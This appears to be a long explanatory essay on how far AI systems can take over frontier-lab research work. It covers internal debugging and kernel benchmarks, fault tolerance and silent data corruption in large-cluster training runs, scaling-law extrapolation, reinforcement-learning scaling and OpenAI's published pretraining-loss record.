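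GPT-6 Astra scored 32 out of 41 (78.05%) in September 2026. This was clearly better than GPT-5.6 Sol but still below the score OpenAI treats as indicating High capability, the level at which its safety policy calls for stronger safeguards. No model in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) had reached High in self-improvement either. OpenAI has since rated GPT-6.2 Astra as High overall, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), so the September score probably understates what its newest models can do.

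The model scored 78% on bugs that had held up OpenAI's researchers, which is impressive and suggests that AI systems can work with private code. OpenAI interprets the result as a sign that the model can search large codebases, inspect experiments and identify likely causes. The company chose debugging partly because it expects AI systems to improve at it early. Many debugging tasks require searching through a lot of information, which agents do quickly, but don't require building new infrastructure.

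The exact figure is uncertain because the test has only 41 tasks. Each one is worth 2.4 percentage points, and the usual 95% margin of error for a score like this is about 13 points either way. The choice of bugs is a more important limitation. OpenAI could only include bugs that somebody had eventually found, so the test can't include the worst silent bugs, which made a model slightly worse and were never noticed. Most of the tasks also start with the information that something is wrong, which the Hugging Face team had to work out for themselves.

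KernelGen 1P tests a different part of the infrastructure. A kernel is a small program that carries out one operation on a chip, such as multiplying two matrices. A training run calls its kernels so often that a slightly faster one can save a lot of compute. Models have learned from a great deal of public code and advice for Nvidia's chips, but KernelGen 1P uses OpenAI's own hardware, about which the public knows far less.

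The agent gets reference materials, a place to write and run code, and tests of speed and correctness. It has to write a correct kernel that runs faster than the existing one, and it isn't allowed to cheat, for instance by moving the work to the CPU or faking the timing. OpenAI plotted the scores without stating them in the text, but wrote that GPT-6 Astra "performs strongly". The smaller GPT-6 Sol did worse than the older GPT-5.6 Sol.

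An agent that can work on unfamiliar hardware from reference materials doesn't need to have seen it in training. But someone has to write those materials and the tests, and a lab bringing up a new chip may not have good versions of either.

OpenAI's two earlier internal tests had opposite problems. One of them, Monorepo-Bench, measured whether a model could make the kind of code changes that OpenAI's engineers make in the company's main repository. By mid-2026 it was becoming saturated. Working in a large private codebase is apparently no longer much of an obstacle for the best models when the desired change is clear and automatic tests can check it.

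OPQA, short for OpenAI-Proof Q&A, was built to be harder. OpenAI collected problems that had each delayed a major project by at least a day, such as an unexplained drop in performance or a strange training curve, and gave the model the relevant code and records. Some of these problems had no solution under the test conditions, perhaps because the engineer who solved the original had rerun a job on the cluster or asked the person who wrote the code, which the model could not do with only saved files. Low scores on OPQA were therefore weaker evidence of a gap in ability than they seemed, much like the scores on CORE-Bench that were held down by faulty answer keys.

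Only two of the five tests in OpenAI's self-improvement suite currently depend on private material. The other three use a small public training setup, open models and data science competitions.

### Is privacy still a barrier?

Evidence suggests that the privacy of a lab's code is now a small barrier for an AI system working inside the lab. As of May 2026, Claude had written more than 80% of the code that Anthropic was adding to its codebase. Even if much of that code was routine, Claude could hardly have written it without understanding Anthropic's private code.

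In a more demanding case that Anthropic also describes, a routine upgrade had started to crash tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the cluster and little more than some text about the problem. Claude went through the running jobs, tested one environment setting at a time and found that one obscure debugging option was causing the crashes. It then reproduced the crash reliably and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, and Anthropic estimates that a person would normally have needed two to three days.

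Anthropic picked this example, presumably because it went well. The failure was also a crash, so the investigator could see at once whether a change had helped, which made trying the settings one by one a good strategy. If there were 60 settings and each test took two minutes, an agent could check them all in two hours. For Hugging Face's bug, each test meant training two models for long enough to see a gap. At a day per test, checking 60 suspects would take two months, or a lot of extra chips. Reading faster doesn't shorten an agent's training runs, so a good guess about where to look matters much more.

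An unfamiliar codebase may in some ways be easier for an agent than for a person. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors in Anthropic's service to customers by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. According to Anthropic, fixing other people's bugs requires holding a lot of unfamiliar context in mind, which people find difficult. Many people would also find the work too boring to start.

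Claude is also replacing some of the help that staff used to get from each other. One Anthropic employee said that staff used to rely on small favours, such as helping a colleague get a script running. The employee found Claude faster, but said that each request to it was a lost chance to work with another person. This is one person's impression, but it suggests that newcomers to the codebase now depend less on finding the right colleague.

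Other results are less encouraging. Anthropic found that an automatic review by Claude would have caught, before release, about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website. By OpenAI's November estimates, agents also did poorly at writing the code that serves models to users. Neither result shows that the agents struggled because the code was private. They could read it, and code that has to be fast and reliable under heavy load is hard to write anywhere.

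Privacy makes it hard for people outside the lab to evaluate its agents. An agent at OpenAI can open and search the codebase, but an independent evaluator usually can't. The evaluator sees GPT-6 Astra's debugging score, but can't inspect the 41 bugs, see how OpenAI chose them, or check whether the grader accepted a poor fix.

Open training projects offer a partial substitute. An evaluator could put the seed mistake back into a public training library, ask an agent to train a model with that library, and see whether the agent detects that the model is worse than it should be. Hugging Face has described this bug in detail, so the description may be in a current model's training data. A fair test would need a silent bug that nobody has written about.

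## What changes when a training run fills a cluster?

The code that a lab's agents read and edit eventually has to run on many thousands of chips at once. Someone reproducing the optimiser paper on eight chips can mostly ignore the hardware, because it nearly always works. In a frontier-scale run, something breaks every few hours or even minutes, and the staff have to keep a single calculation going for weeks or months despite these failures.

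### One model on thousands of chips

A frontier model doesn't fit in one chip's memory, and one chip would need thousands of years to train it. Engineers usually combine three ways of splitting the work:

- Data parallelism: Each group of chips works on its own copy of the model, using a different part of the batch. At the end of the step, the groups add up their gradients so that every copy makes the same change to its weights.
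- Tensor parallelism: Several chips share the work of each layer, as they did in Hugging Face's run. They have to exchange partial results within every layer, so engineers usually keep them in the same server.
- Pipeline parallelism: Each group of chips holds a few consecutive layers and passes its output to the next group, as on an assembly line. Engineers cut the batch into small pieces and feed them in one after another, so that the later groups don't sit idle for long.

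Meta divided the work in three ways to train the largest version of Llama 3, a model with 405 billion weights released in 2024. At the run's largest scale, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta split each layer across 8 chips, divided the layers into 16 stages and ran 128 copies of this setup. That took 8 × 16 × 128 = 16,384 Nvidia GPUs.

All 16,384 chips have to finish a step before any can complete the next. If one chip fails, its copy of the model is missing a piece and can't compute its gradients, which the other 127 copies need before they can continue. In the standard design, the whole job then stops while software swaps in a working machine, reconnects all the chips and restarts them from the last checkpoint.

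### How often a run stops

During 54 days of Llama 3's pretraining, the job stopped 466 times. Meta had planned 47 of these stops, for maintenance or to change something, and the other 419 were unexpected, an average of one every 3.1 hours. Meta attributed about 78% of the unexpected stops to confirmed or suspected hardware problems.

The individual chips were very reliable. With 16,384 of them and 3.1 hours between stops, each chip caused a stop about once in six years. At that rate, the reproducer's eight chips would cause one about every nine months. If failures are independent, doubling the number of chips halves the time between stops, so a run on 100,000 GPUs would stop about every 30 minutes. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told Stratechery in *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment* that GPT-6 Astra was the company's first run on more than 100,000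 GPUs.

Each stop wastes whatever the chips have done since the last checkpoint. Saving more often reduces that loss, but saving also takes time. Young's formula, from 1974, gives roughly the best interval between saves:

T = √(2 × S × M)

If a training run saves its progress every T hours, each save takes S hours, and failures come M hours apart on average, then saving takes a fraction S/T of the time. A failure comes, on average, halfway between two saves, so repeating the lost work takes another T/(2M).

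Suppose a save takes one minute. With 186 minutes between failures, as for Llama 3, the best interval between saves is about 19 minutes, and the run loses 5% of its time to saving and 5% to repeated work. With 30 minutes between failures, as on the larger cluster, the best interval is under 8 minutes and the total loss is 26%. That is equivalent to losing 26,000 chips, not counting restart time.

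One run's failure rate, scaled to cluster size, only roughly predicts another's. The survey *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024) reports that when Meta trained an earlier model, OPT, on 992 GPUs, it had more than 40 interruptions in two weeks. That is about six times Llama 3's rate per chip. New generations of hardware also tend to fail more at first.

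Meta's measurements near 100,000 GPUs were worse than simple arithmetic suggests. In *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026) report 18 minutes between failures. Restarting took up to 10 minutes, even after a lot of work to speed it up. Setting up the network connections took 17 seconds on 16,000 GPUs but about 200 seconds on 98,000, and the first training step after a restart could take several minutes instead of the usual 20 seconds. A 10-minute restart leaves 8 useful minutes in every 18, or 44%.

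Larger clusters would make this design unworkable. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest model* reports that Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has mentioned plans to bring 400,000 GPUs online after Astra. If one run used them all and failed at Meta's rate, it would stop every four and a half minutes, so a system that needed ten minutes to restart would hardly ever complete a step.

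### Keeping the healthy chips working

Engineers have found ways to reduce most of these losses. The time spent saving was the easiest to cut. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that copies each machine's state into ordinary memory on other machines while the network is idle. It can save after every step, so a failure destroys very little work, and it slows training by less than 0.9%.

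ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, also shortened the restarts. It keeps spare machines switched on, checked and ready to join. When a failure has no obvious cause, the system removes every machine that might be responsible and restarts without them, leaving the diagnosis for later. This sometimes removes healthy machines, but leaving a few idle wastes much less computing time than stopping thousands during a diagnosis. One three-month job on 9,600 GPUs spent 97% of its time on productive training.

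Meta changed the design so that most of the cluster doesn't have to restart. Its engineers divided 98,000 GPUs into 12 replicas, each with its own copy of the model. When a chip fails, only its replica goes offline, and the other 11 continue training with a smaller batch. The repaired replica later copies the current weights from a healthy one. It has done no training in that step, so it contributes a gradient of zero and finishes the step with the same weights as the others.

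In each 18-minute period, the cluster now stops for 3 minutes, runs at 11/12 of its speed for 7 minutes, and at full speed for 8. The useful share is (8 + 7 × 11/12) / 18, or 80%.

Google took a similar approach with its own chips, TPUs. It trained Gemini 2.5 across several groups of 8,960 TPUs in more than one data centre, according to *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (2026). When part of the system failed, the rest continued after a pause of tens of seconds, compared with ten minutes or more under the earlier method. *Gemini 2.5* (2025) reports that the TPUs spent 93.4% of the run computing. Half of the remaining time went on these short pauses and half on rare cases in which the method didn't work.

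For still larger clusters, *SPARe* (Lee, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving machines some of each other's data, so that if one fails, the others can do its work. In simulations of up to 600,000 GPUs, this cut training time by 40 to 50% compared with keeping full duplicates. But each chip had to do two to three times as much computation, and nobody has a cluster that large to test the method on.

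### Chips that give wrong answers

Silent data corruption, in which a damaged chip keeps running but sometimes gets a calculation wrong, is harder to notice than a crash. In a large run the error spreads quickly, because every copy of the model adds in the gradients from all the others.

Meta attributed six of Llama 3's interruptions to silent corruption, about one every nine days. At the same rate per chip, eight chips would have one about every 50 years, so a person or agent who reproduces papers on that many is unlikely ever to see it. *Gemini* (2023) says Google expected corruption to affect the training of its first Gemini model every week or two. These figures cover only the errors that somebody noticed or expected to notice.

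In a later Meta run, which trained a model with two trillion weights on about 32,000 GPUs, 32 neighbouring weights suddenly jumped by more than ten million. Salpekar and colleagues identified the server that held those weights and confirmed with diagnostic tools that it was faulty. Over the whole run, they traced 37 interruptions from corruption and other numerical errors to seven servers. Finding the cause took between several hours and several days.

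The usual way to catch a chip like this is to run the same calculation twice and compare the results. With ordinary training software, the results can differ because of rounding even when the hardware is working correctly. Meta and Google both built versions of their training software that give exactly the same output every time, so any difference must come from the hardware.

ByteDance uses a quick method to find one faulty machine among many. Suppose there are 24 machines, numbered 0 to 23. In the first round, the system divides them into six groups of four neighbours, and each group repeats a small version of the training job. The fault appears in the group with machines 12 to 15. In the second round, the system groups machines whose numbers leave the same remainder when divided by six. This time the fault appears in the group with machines 1, 7, 13 and 19. Only machine 13 was in both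 groups, so it is the faulty one.

This works if only one machine is faulty, which ByteDance says is typical, and the fault appears during both rounds. Some faults are too intermittent for that. In one case, locating an error that depended on the type of data took more than eight hours of stress testing.

### Slow machines

A machine can also work correctly but slowly, and then every other machine has to wait for it. Suppose each server is unusually slow on one step in a thousand. A job on one server would hardly be affected. But Llama 3 used 2,048 servers, and the chance that none of them would be slow in a given step is 0.999²⁰⁴⁸, or 13%. Slow servers would therefore delay about 87% of steps.

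Slow machines are hard to identify because the whole cluster slows down together. Salpekar and colleagues look at how long each GPU spends exchanging data with the others, and suspect the one that spends the least time, since it starts last, when the others are already waiting. ByteDance recorded 442 unexplained slowdowns in three months. Its system handles them by comparing, every ten seconds, what the training programs on different machines are doing. After five rounds, it removes the group of machines that has stood out most often.

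In the worst case, a machine never finishes its part. One of ByteDance's jobs froze while testing the model, and the company's system traced the problem to six connected machines, removed all six and restarted training. Engineers then spent several days testing the removed machines and found that two had defective processors. If they had diagnosed the fault before restarting, the rest of the cluster would have been idle for those days.

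Training can slow down without any fault. Llama 3's training speed varied by 1 to 2% over the day because the GPUs ran slower in the midday heat.

### Loss spikes

Sometimes the loss jumps partway through training. It may recover within a few steps, or it may keep rising until the model is useless. Bad data, a learning rate that is too high, a software bug or a damaged chip can all cause this. Engineers may return to an earlier checkpoint and skip the batches just before the jump, or lower the learning rate.

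The cause is often unclear from the curve. In one month, a value such as the loss stopped being a valid number in four of ByteDance's jobs on more than 2,000 GPUs. The infrastructure caused three of these failures and the researchers' own code caused one. ByteDance's system checks for causes in order, starting with quick tests of the chips and the network. It then has every machine perform the same training step and checks that the results match exactly. If they do, it tries a restart, then removes recent code changes, and only then starts the group tests described above.

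Small experiments may end before a rare spike appears. The billion-weight model from the optimiser paper trains on 20 billion tokens, in 20,000 steps of a million tokens each. Meta's schedule for Llama 3 was 1.2 million steps long. If a new optimiser caused a serious spike once in every 200,000 steps, about nine out of ten small runs would finish without one, while the large run would have six on average.

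Meta, however, saw few loss spikes when training Llama 3 and never had to intervene to stop the loss from diverging. It used a variant of Adam and started cautiously with small batches, which it enlarged later. A lab that changes its optimiser has less reason to expect a stable run, because it is departing from a recipe with this kind of record.

### How OpenAI trained GPT-4.5

In a 2025 discussion, OpenAI staff were unusually frank about training GPT-4.5, the company's largest model at the time. They had started the project about two years before the release and spent a year preparing, which included several large trial runs. Lockwood's notes on the discussion, *GPT-4.5*, quote chief system architect Amin Tootoonchian as saying that no single cluster had enough compute. The team therefore had to train across several, which required changes to software that had worked for GPT-4.

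The team started the run with known problems unsolved, as it usually does, because waiting for a perfect system would have delayed the run too long. Hardware failures were frequent at first and became much rarer later. At one point the estimated time to completion was two years, but it fell as the team fixed problems and improved the system during training.

One problem was a crash that happened once every hundred or thousand steps. The job could restart from a checkpoint each time, so the team could easily have put up with it. The team also had several other unexplained faults with different symptoms. In a vote on the most likely cause, the correct answer came last. According to the quotations in Deciphr AI's *Pre-Training GPT-4.5*, the cause was a bug in "a simple summation" in PyTorch, the public software library that OpenAI and most other labs build on. The bug was in code that most users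 never run, but OpenAI's model did. Fixing it made all the other faults disappear too.

This bug was in public code, so secrecy didn't make it hard to find. An error that appears once in a thousand steps on a huge cluster may not appear in a short test on eight chips. The people who knew the system best also had good reasons to suspect their own complicated code before an operation as simple as addition.

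During the run, staff spent much of their time watching loss curves and other measurements, which one of them compared to "reading tea leaves". When asked how often something looked really bad but turned out to be fine, a team member guessed about half the time, and said a lower figure would mean they weren't watching closely enough.

### Deciding during the run

If a small experiment gives a strange result, the researcher can run it again. Hugging Face discarded a trillion tokens of training and started over, which was feasible because its model was small. Training Llama 3 took 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, about 2,000 times as much compute as Hugging Face discarded. At 400 trillion operations a second per chip, that is 26 million chip-hours. If a chip-hour costs $2, a second run to check the first would cost over $50 million and occupy the cluster for about two months.

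Labs can rarely test even their infrastructure at full size. Meta's engineers could run their new system on 98,000 GPUs only once, for a short time. When they deliberately caused a failure, the cluster stalled for about twice as long as they had expected, partly because of a bug and partly because equipment that prevents sudden changes in power use reacted when all the chips stopped together. To find out whether losing replicas would make the model worse, they had to use much smaller models on 256 GPUs. They acknowledged that extrapolating from these was questionable, but wrote that almost nobody can afford repeated full-scale comparisons.

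Staff therefore have to judge a run while it is still going. Suppose the lab in the running example adopts the new optimiser, and halfway through the big run the loss drifts slightly above the predicted curve. The team can continue and hope the loss returns to the curve. They can go back to last week's checkpoint and try a lower learning rate, which loses a week of training. Or they can switch back to Adam and rebuild its running averages from scratch. They can't run all three options at full size to compare them.

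Waiting for more evidence also risks losing training time. Suppose an investigation stops the run for 6 hours, while ignoring a real fault wastes 48 hours of training. If half of the alarms are real, ignoring one wastes 24 hours on average, so the team should investigate. If only one in twenty is real, the average loss is 2.4 hours, so the team should keep training. On 100,000 chips at $2 an hour each, a day's delay costs $4.8 million. The hard part is estimating the chance that a particular alarm is real, since the team may never have trained a model of this kind.

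The team may also change the run deliberately. During Llama 3's pretraining, Meta added more mathematics, more text in languages other than English and more recent web pages, and cut back on sources it had found to be poor. ByteDance's engineers restarted jobs by hand 9,582 times in three months to change code or data, and these restarts made up 17% of the incidents they recorded. After improving the software, they sometimes roll the run back a few steps and check that the new loss curve matches the old one exactly. They hold changes that aren't urgent until the next hardware failure, when the job has to restart anyway, or for up to a day if nothing breaks.

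All these changes make a big run a poor experiment. If the model improves after the team has changed the data, fixed a bug and replaced 50 machines, nobody can be sure which change helped. Someone reproducing a paper can train the model twice and change only one thing between the runs.

### How much of this is routine?

Most of the failures need no judgement. Of the 419 unexpected interruptions to Llama 3's training, only three required significant manual work, and automation handled the rest. In 19 of ByteDance's largest jobs, removing a machine that had failed a basic health check fixed 33% of failures, and retrying fixed another 23%. Only about 1% needed the group tests. These systems follow fixed rules, and a lab doesn't need an AI researcher to run them.

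Engineers can also rehearse some large-scale problems without a GPU cluster. Meta built a tool that imitates a 100,000-GPU job on ordinary processors by skipping the calculations. It showed that the step in which replicas agree on which of them are healthy would take 9 seconds at full size. The engineers reduced this to 0.7 seconds before the real cluster was ready, and the step took the same time on the real cluster. An agent could do a lot of useful work with a tool like this, although it can't reveal a faulty chip or a loss spike.

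Most experiments inside a lab are also far smaller than the runs described here. On one day in November 2022, 43% of the TPU allocations run by Google's users had 64 chips or fewer, according to figures in *TPU v4* (2023). ByteDance's three months of records cover 778,135 training jobs and about 55,000 incidents, so at least 93% of the jobs had no incidents. For everyday experiments like these, the hardware matters little more than it does to someone reproducing a paper.

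The few cases that remain include those that waste the most time. Automation can replace a dead chip in minutes, but Meta's staff sometimes needed days to find a corrupt one, and a wrong decision about a drifting loss can waste weeks. AI systems may be able to help here too. OpenAI estimates that its agents already handle most tasks in monitoring training runs, and it described Astra as its first model for which other models played a significant role in supervising training, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Supervising could mean anything from watching the loss curves to grading the model's answers, so we can't tell from this whether an AI has ever decided to roll back a frontier-scale run.

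## How do labs use small experiments to predict large ones?

Before a big run, labs use much smaller runs to predict its loss curve. Staff need that curve to tell whether the big run's loss is drifting higher than expected. Labs also need such predictions to choose among the many changes proposed for the big run, since they can make very few attempts at full size.

Someone reproducing the optimiser paper doesn't have to extrapolate. If the paper reports a result for a model with one billion weights, the reproducer trains a model of that size and compares the two results. Even a paper about scaling laws lists the model sizes to train and includes a curve to check against.

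### A ladder of runs

The usual method is to train a series of models of increasing size, called a ladder, and fit a curve to their losses:

L(C) = E + A × C^(−a)

Here C is the compute used to train a model, and L(C) is the model's final loss. E is the part of the loss that no amount of compute would remove, because nobody can predict text perfectly. A sets the size of the removable part, and the exponent a sets how quickly that part shrinks as compute grows. If C is measured in multiples of the smallest run's compute, A is the gap between that run's loss and E.

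A lab might go through these steps:

1. Choose the sizes. The smallest model could have one billion weights and train on 20 billion tokens, like the one in the optimiser paper. Each further model, or rung, gets ten times as much compute. To use it, the lab can increase both the weights and the tokens by √10, or about 3.2. The third rung then has 10 billion weights and 200 billion tokens.
2. Train every rung with the same recipe, and measure the loss on text that none of the models saw in training.
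3. Find the values of E, A and a that bring the curve closest to the measured losses.
4. Extend the curve to the compute of the planned run.
5. Do the same for each proposed change, and compare the curves at that compute.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the lab's current recipe gives losses of 2.700, 2.494 and 2.331 on the three rungs. The first tenfold increase in compute lowered the loss by 0.206 and the second by 0.163, which is 0.794 times as much. On a curve of this form, every tenfold increase multiplies the improvement by the same factor, 10^(−a), so a is 0.10. If the improvements keep shrinking at this rate forever, they add up to 0.206 / (1 − 0.794), or 1.00. This total is A, and subtracting it from the first loss gives E, which is 2.70 − 1.00 = 1.70.

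The curve predicts a loss of 1.70 + 10,000^(−0.10), or 2.098, for a run with 10,000 times the compute of the smallest one. That is enough compute to train a model with 100 billion weights on two trillion tokens. One chip of the kind described earlier would need about 95 years for that run, but just over a year to train all three rungs.

### Two curves that cross

Suppose the lab is considering a new method to replace its current recipe, the baseline. The baseline's loss follows 1.70 + 1.00x^(−0.10), and the new method's loss follows 1.70 + 0.95x^(−0.09), where x is compute relative to the smallest run.

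| Compute (x) | Weights | Baseline's loss | New method's loss | New method's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 billion | 2.700 | 2.650 | 0.050 |
| 10 | 3.2 billion | 2.494 | 2.472 | 0.022 |
| 100 | 10 billion | 2.331 | 2.328 | 0.003 |
| 1,000 | 32 billion | 2.201 | 2.210 | −0.009 |
| 10,000 | 100 billion | 2.098 | 2.115 | −0.017 |

The new method wins on all three rungs that the lab trained, but its lead is shrinking fast. The curves cross where 0.95x^(−0.09) = x^(−0.10), or x^0.01 = 1/0.95, which gives x ≈ 169, and the baseline is better beyond that point. A team that looked only at the winner of each comparison would still adopt the new method.

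These differences in loss look tiny, but they correspond to large differences in compute. At x = 1, the baseline would need 67% more compute to match the new method. At x = 10,000, the baseline could match the new method with about a third less compute. A lab that adopted the new method because of its smallest run would in effect waste about a third of its compute at the larger scale.

The decision requires a very precise estimate of the exponent. If the new method's exponent were 0.095 instead of 0.090, the curves would cross at about x = 28,500, and the new method would have the lower loss in the planned run, at 2.096. The break-even exponent is about 0.0944, so an error of less than 0.005 can reverse the choice.

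A measurement error of only 0.004 can change which method a lab expects to win. Suppose the new method's loss at the middle rung is measured as 2.476 instead of 2.472, perhaps because of an unlucky random seed. Fitting all three constants to the new numbers gives a predicted loss of 2.092 at x = 10,000, so the lab would now expect the new method to win.

Labs can reduce this risk by using more than three rungs and repeating runs with different seeds. They can also fit both methods with the same E, on the assumption that the unpredictable part of the text doesn't depend on the training method. With E held at 1.70, the bad measurement hardly changes the forecast, and reversing the choice would take an error of about 0.014 on the largest rung. The most reliable check is to train another rung. At x = 1,000 the baseline would already be ahead, but training both methods at that size would take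 a fifth as much compute as the planned run, so the lab can't do it for every idea.

A reproducer working at x = 1 would correctly report that the new method beats the baseline by 0.05. An error of 0.004 wouldn't change that conclusion.

### Carrying the learning rate to a larger model

A ladder of smaller models reliably predicts a large model's results only if the lab has trained the model at each size about equally well. The learning rate makes this hard, because its best value usually changes with model size, and a lab can't search for the best value at full size.

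In an ordinary setup, the best learning rate falls as the layers get wider. Each unit in a layer adds up n inputs, each multiplied by a weight, where n is the width of the previous layer. Adam changes each weight by roughly the learning rate, η, regardless of the gradient's size. These changes tend to push the sum in the same direction, so one step changes the unit's output by about n × η × the typical size of an input. If n grows tenfold and η stays the same, each step changes the output about ten times as much, and training may become unstable.

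Maximal update parametrisation, or μP, is a set of rules for adjusting training as a model gets wider, so that the best settings for a small model, once scaled, should be close to the best for a large one. For the large matrices inside a model trained with Adam, the main rule is to divide the learning rate by the same factor by which the width grows. If a learning rate of 0.008 is best at a width of 256, the lab would use 0.00025 at a width of 8,192, which is 32 times wider. Other rules set the size of the initial random weights and scale the model's final output. Together, the rules let every layer learn as much as possible at each step without its outputs growing with the width.

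In 2022, Greg Yang, Edward Hu and colleagues tuned a model with 40 million weights and used its settings to train a version of GPT-3 with 6.7 billion. The larger model got better results than OpenAI had published for a model of that size. Tuning took 7% as much compute as pretraining the large model.

The basic rules deal with width, but a larger model usually also has more layers, bigger batches and a longer training run, which need separate rules. A new optimiser can need different rules too, because dividing the learning rate by the width follows from how Adam sizes its steps. If the lab in the running example applied Adam's rule to an optimiser that works on whole matrices, the learning rate could get further from its best value with each rung. The new optimiser's curve would then be too shallow, perhaps with an exponent of 0.090 instead of the 0.095 that good tuning would have given,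 and the lab would reject a method it should have adopted.

### From Kaplan to GPT-4

Researchers have used curves like these to plan language models since 2020, when Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI showed that loss falls smoothly as a power of model size, data and compute. They concluded that a lab with ten times more compute should train a model more than five times as large on only about twice as many tokens.

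In 2022, DeepMind trained more than 400 models and found instead that weights and tokens should grow at about the same rate. The team attributed part of the disagreement to the earlier learning-rate schedules, which had not matched the length of each run. To test the new rule, they trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It beat a model four times its size that had used about the same compute. The earlier curves had fitted their own data well despite the flaw in how the small models were trained.

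OpenAI then used the method on GPT-4, released in 2023. It fitted a curve to models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute and accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss. This was a much longer extrapolation than in the example above, where the planned run uses 100 times the compute of the largest rung. However, OpenAI was predicting the loss of a single recipe. An error of 0.01 would have been barely visible on its chart, but could be enough to make a lab choose the worse of two methods.

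### Predicting reinforcement learning

Labs have less experience predicting the results of reinforcement learning, although they spend more and more compute on it. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) note in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* that OpenAI used more than ten times as much of this compute for its o3 model as for o1. Their study used over 400,000 GPU-hours, mostly to train a model with eight billion weights to solve maths problems. They held 1,000 problems out of training and had the model attempt each one 16 times every 100 training steps. They scored the model by its pass rate, the share of attempts that were correct.

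A pass rate can't go above 1, so the team fitted an S-shaped curve, which levels off:

R(C) = R₀ + (R_max − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the pass rate at the start, and R_max is the ceiling it approaches with unlimited compute. C_mid is the compute at which the pass rate has risen halfway from R₀ to R_max, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. If B is 2, for example, the pass rate has made 90% of its total gain at three times C_mid.

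With this curve, the team could distinguish methods that learn faster from methods that end up better. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two methods both start at a pass rate of 0.30 and have a B of 1. One has a ceiling of 0.60 and gets halfway from its starting point to its ceiling after 2,000 GPU-hours, while the other has a ceiling of 0.65 and takes 4,000 to get halfway. The first is ahead until 10,000 GPU-hours, after which the second is. Khatri and colleagues saw this pattern with larger batches and longer answers, which both slowed learning at first but led to higher pass rates in the end.

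The team first compared design choices in runs of about 4,000 GPU-hours, partly because their starting recipe became unstable soon after 3,500. They combined the best choices into a recipe called ScaleRL, then removed one choice at a time and trained each version for 16,000 GPU-hours. They fitted the curve to the first half of each run and checked it against the second. They ran the same recipe three times to measure the noise. The estimated ceilings varied by up to 0.015, so the team treated 0.02 as the margin of error.

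In the largest test, the team fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run and predicted the next 50,000. The predicted ceiling was 0.645, and the run levelled off near 0.65. The prediction depended on choosing the right formula first, because the kind of curve that works for pretraining did much worse. Fitted to the same run from 1,500 to 50,000 GPU-hours, it gave a ceiling of 1.0, which would mean the model eventually solves every problem. Leaving out the data before 5,000 GPU-hours lowered that ceiling to 0.74.

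Testing changes separately isn't enough, because a change's effect can depend on the rest of the recipe and the size of the model. The team tried more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer to reduce the mismatch between the program that generates answers and the one that updates weights. In the starting recipe, this raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. In the finished recipe, it made little difference to the eight-billion-weight model but helped a larger one. A lab that tested it only on the smaller model with the finished recipe might have dropped it.

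ScaleRL is good evidence that small runs can guide reinforcement learning, but its prediction covered only a doubling of compute, for a run already in progress with the same model. OpenAI, by contrast, predicted GPT-4's loss from models trained with a ten-thousandth of its compute. Khatri and colleagues leave to future work both tasks in which an agent takes many steps and scaling laws that also cover model size and pretraining compute. The held-out problems came from the same collection as the training problems, and in runs with small batches, the pass rate on the held-out problems kept rising after scores on other tests had stalled.

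*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) compares the S-shaped curve with a simpler one, in which every doubling of compute adds the same amount to the pass rate. Both fitted the measured part of the runs almost perfectly. Predictions were reliable up to about twice the compute in maths, and more variable in coding and planning. The simpler curve must fail eventually because a pass rate can't exceed 100%, but most runs stop long before the pass rate visibly levels off. A lab could therefore have two formulas that fit its small runs equally well but predict different results for the large one.

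### OpenAI's loss record

In November 2026, OpenAI published the pretraining losses of its models since GPT-3.5 in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wanted AI companies to use loss as a shared measure for safety standards, and considered this urgent enough to justify showing competitors where OpenAI stood. OpenAI measured the loss, which the paper calls log-perplexity, on code from its own codebase that it had kept out of training.

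GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to the Chinese technology outlet 虎嗅网's *OpenAI首席科学家称深度学习研究或于2027年前后出现「雪崩式」加速* (2026). The Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報's *OpenAI公開內部模型數據0.732 首席科學家示警AI最快2027年加速自我研發* (2026) reported that an unreleased model has reached 0.732. A loss of 0.91 means the model typically gives the correct token a probability of 40%, and a loss of 0.732 means 48%.

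Most of the recent fall happened within a year. In METR's analysis of the record, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the losses, leaving out the unreleased model. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. A fall of 0.1 would take four and a half years at the old rate but takes less than eight months at the new one.

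Steady growth in compute can't explain this if the recipe stays the same. On the baseline curve above, successive tenfold increases in compute lower the loss by 0.206, 0.163, 0.130 and 0.103, so the loss should fall more and more slowly. Either OpenAI's pretraining compute grew much faster than before, its recipe improved, or the measurement is wrong.

In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong user gw (2026) argues that public information already explains most of the change. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, and its president had described Spud, the model behind the break, as two years of research arriving at once. The company could then catch up quickly using compute that had become available in the meantime. This explanation of the sudden break seems plausible. It also means the slow rate before 2026 is a poor baseline, because it partly reflects that failure to scale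 up pretraining.

AI systems may also have contributed to the fall in loss. 虎嗅网 reports that one researcher on GPT-6.2 Astra's pretraining credited a key insight to discussions with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and that another researcher's idea for an algorithm worked only after Codex suggested a change. These accounts suggest that AI can already help design pretraining experiments, but they aren't enough to determine how much of the fall in loss it caused.

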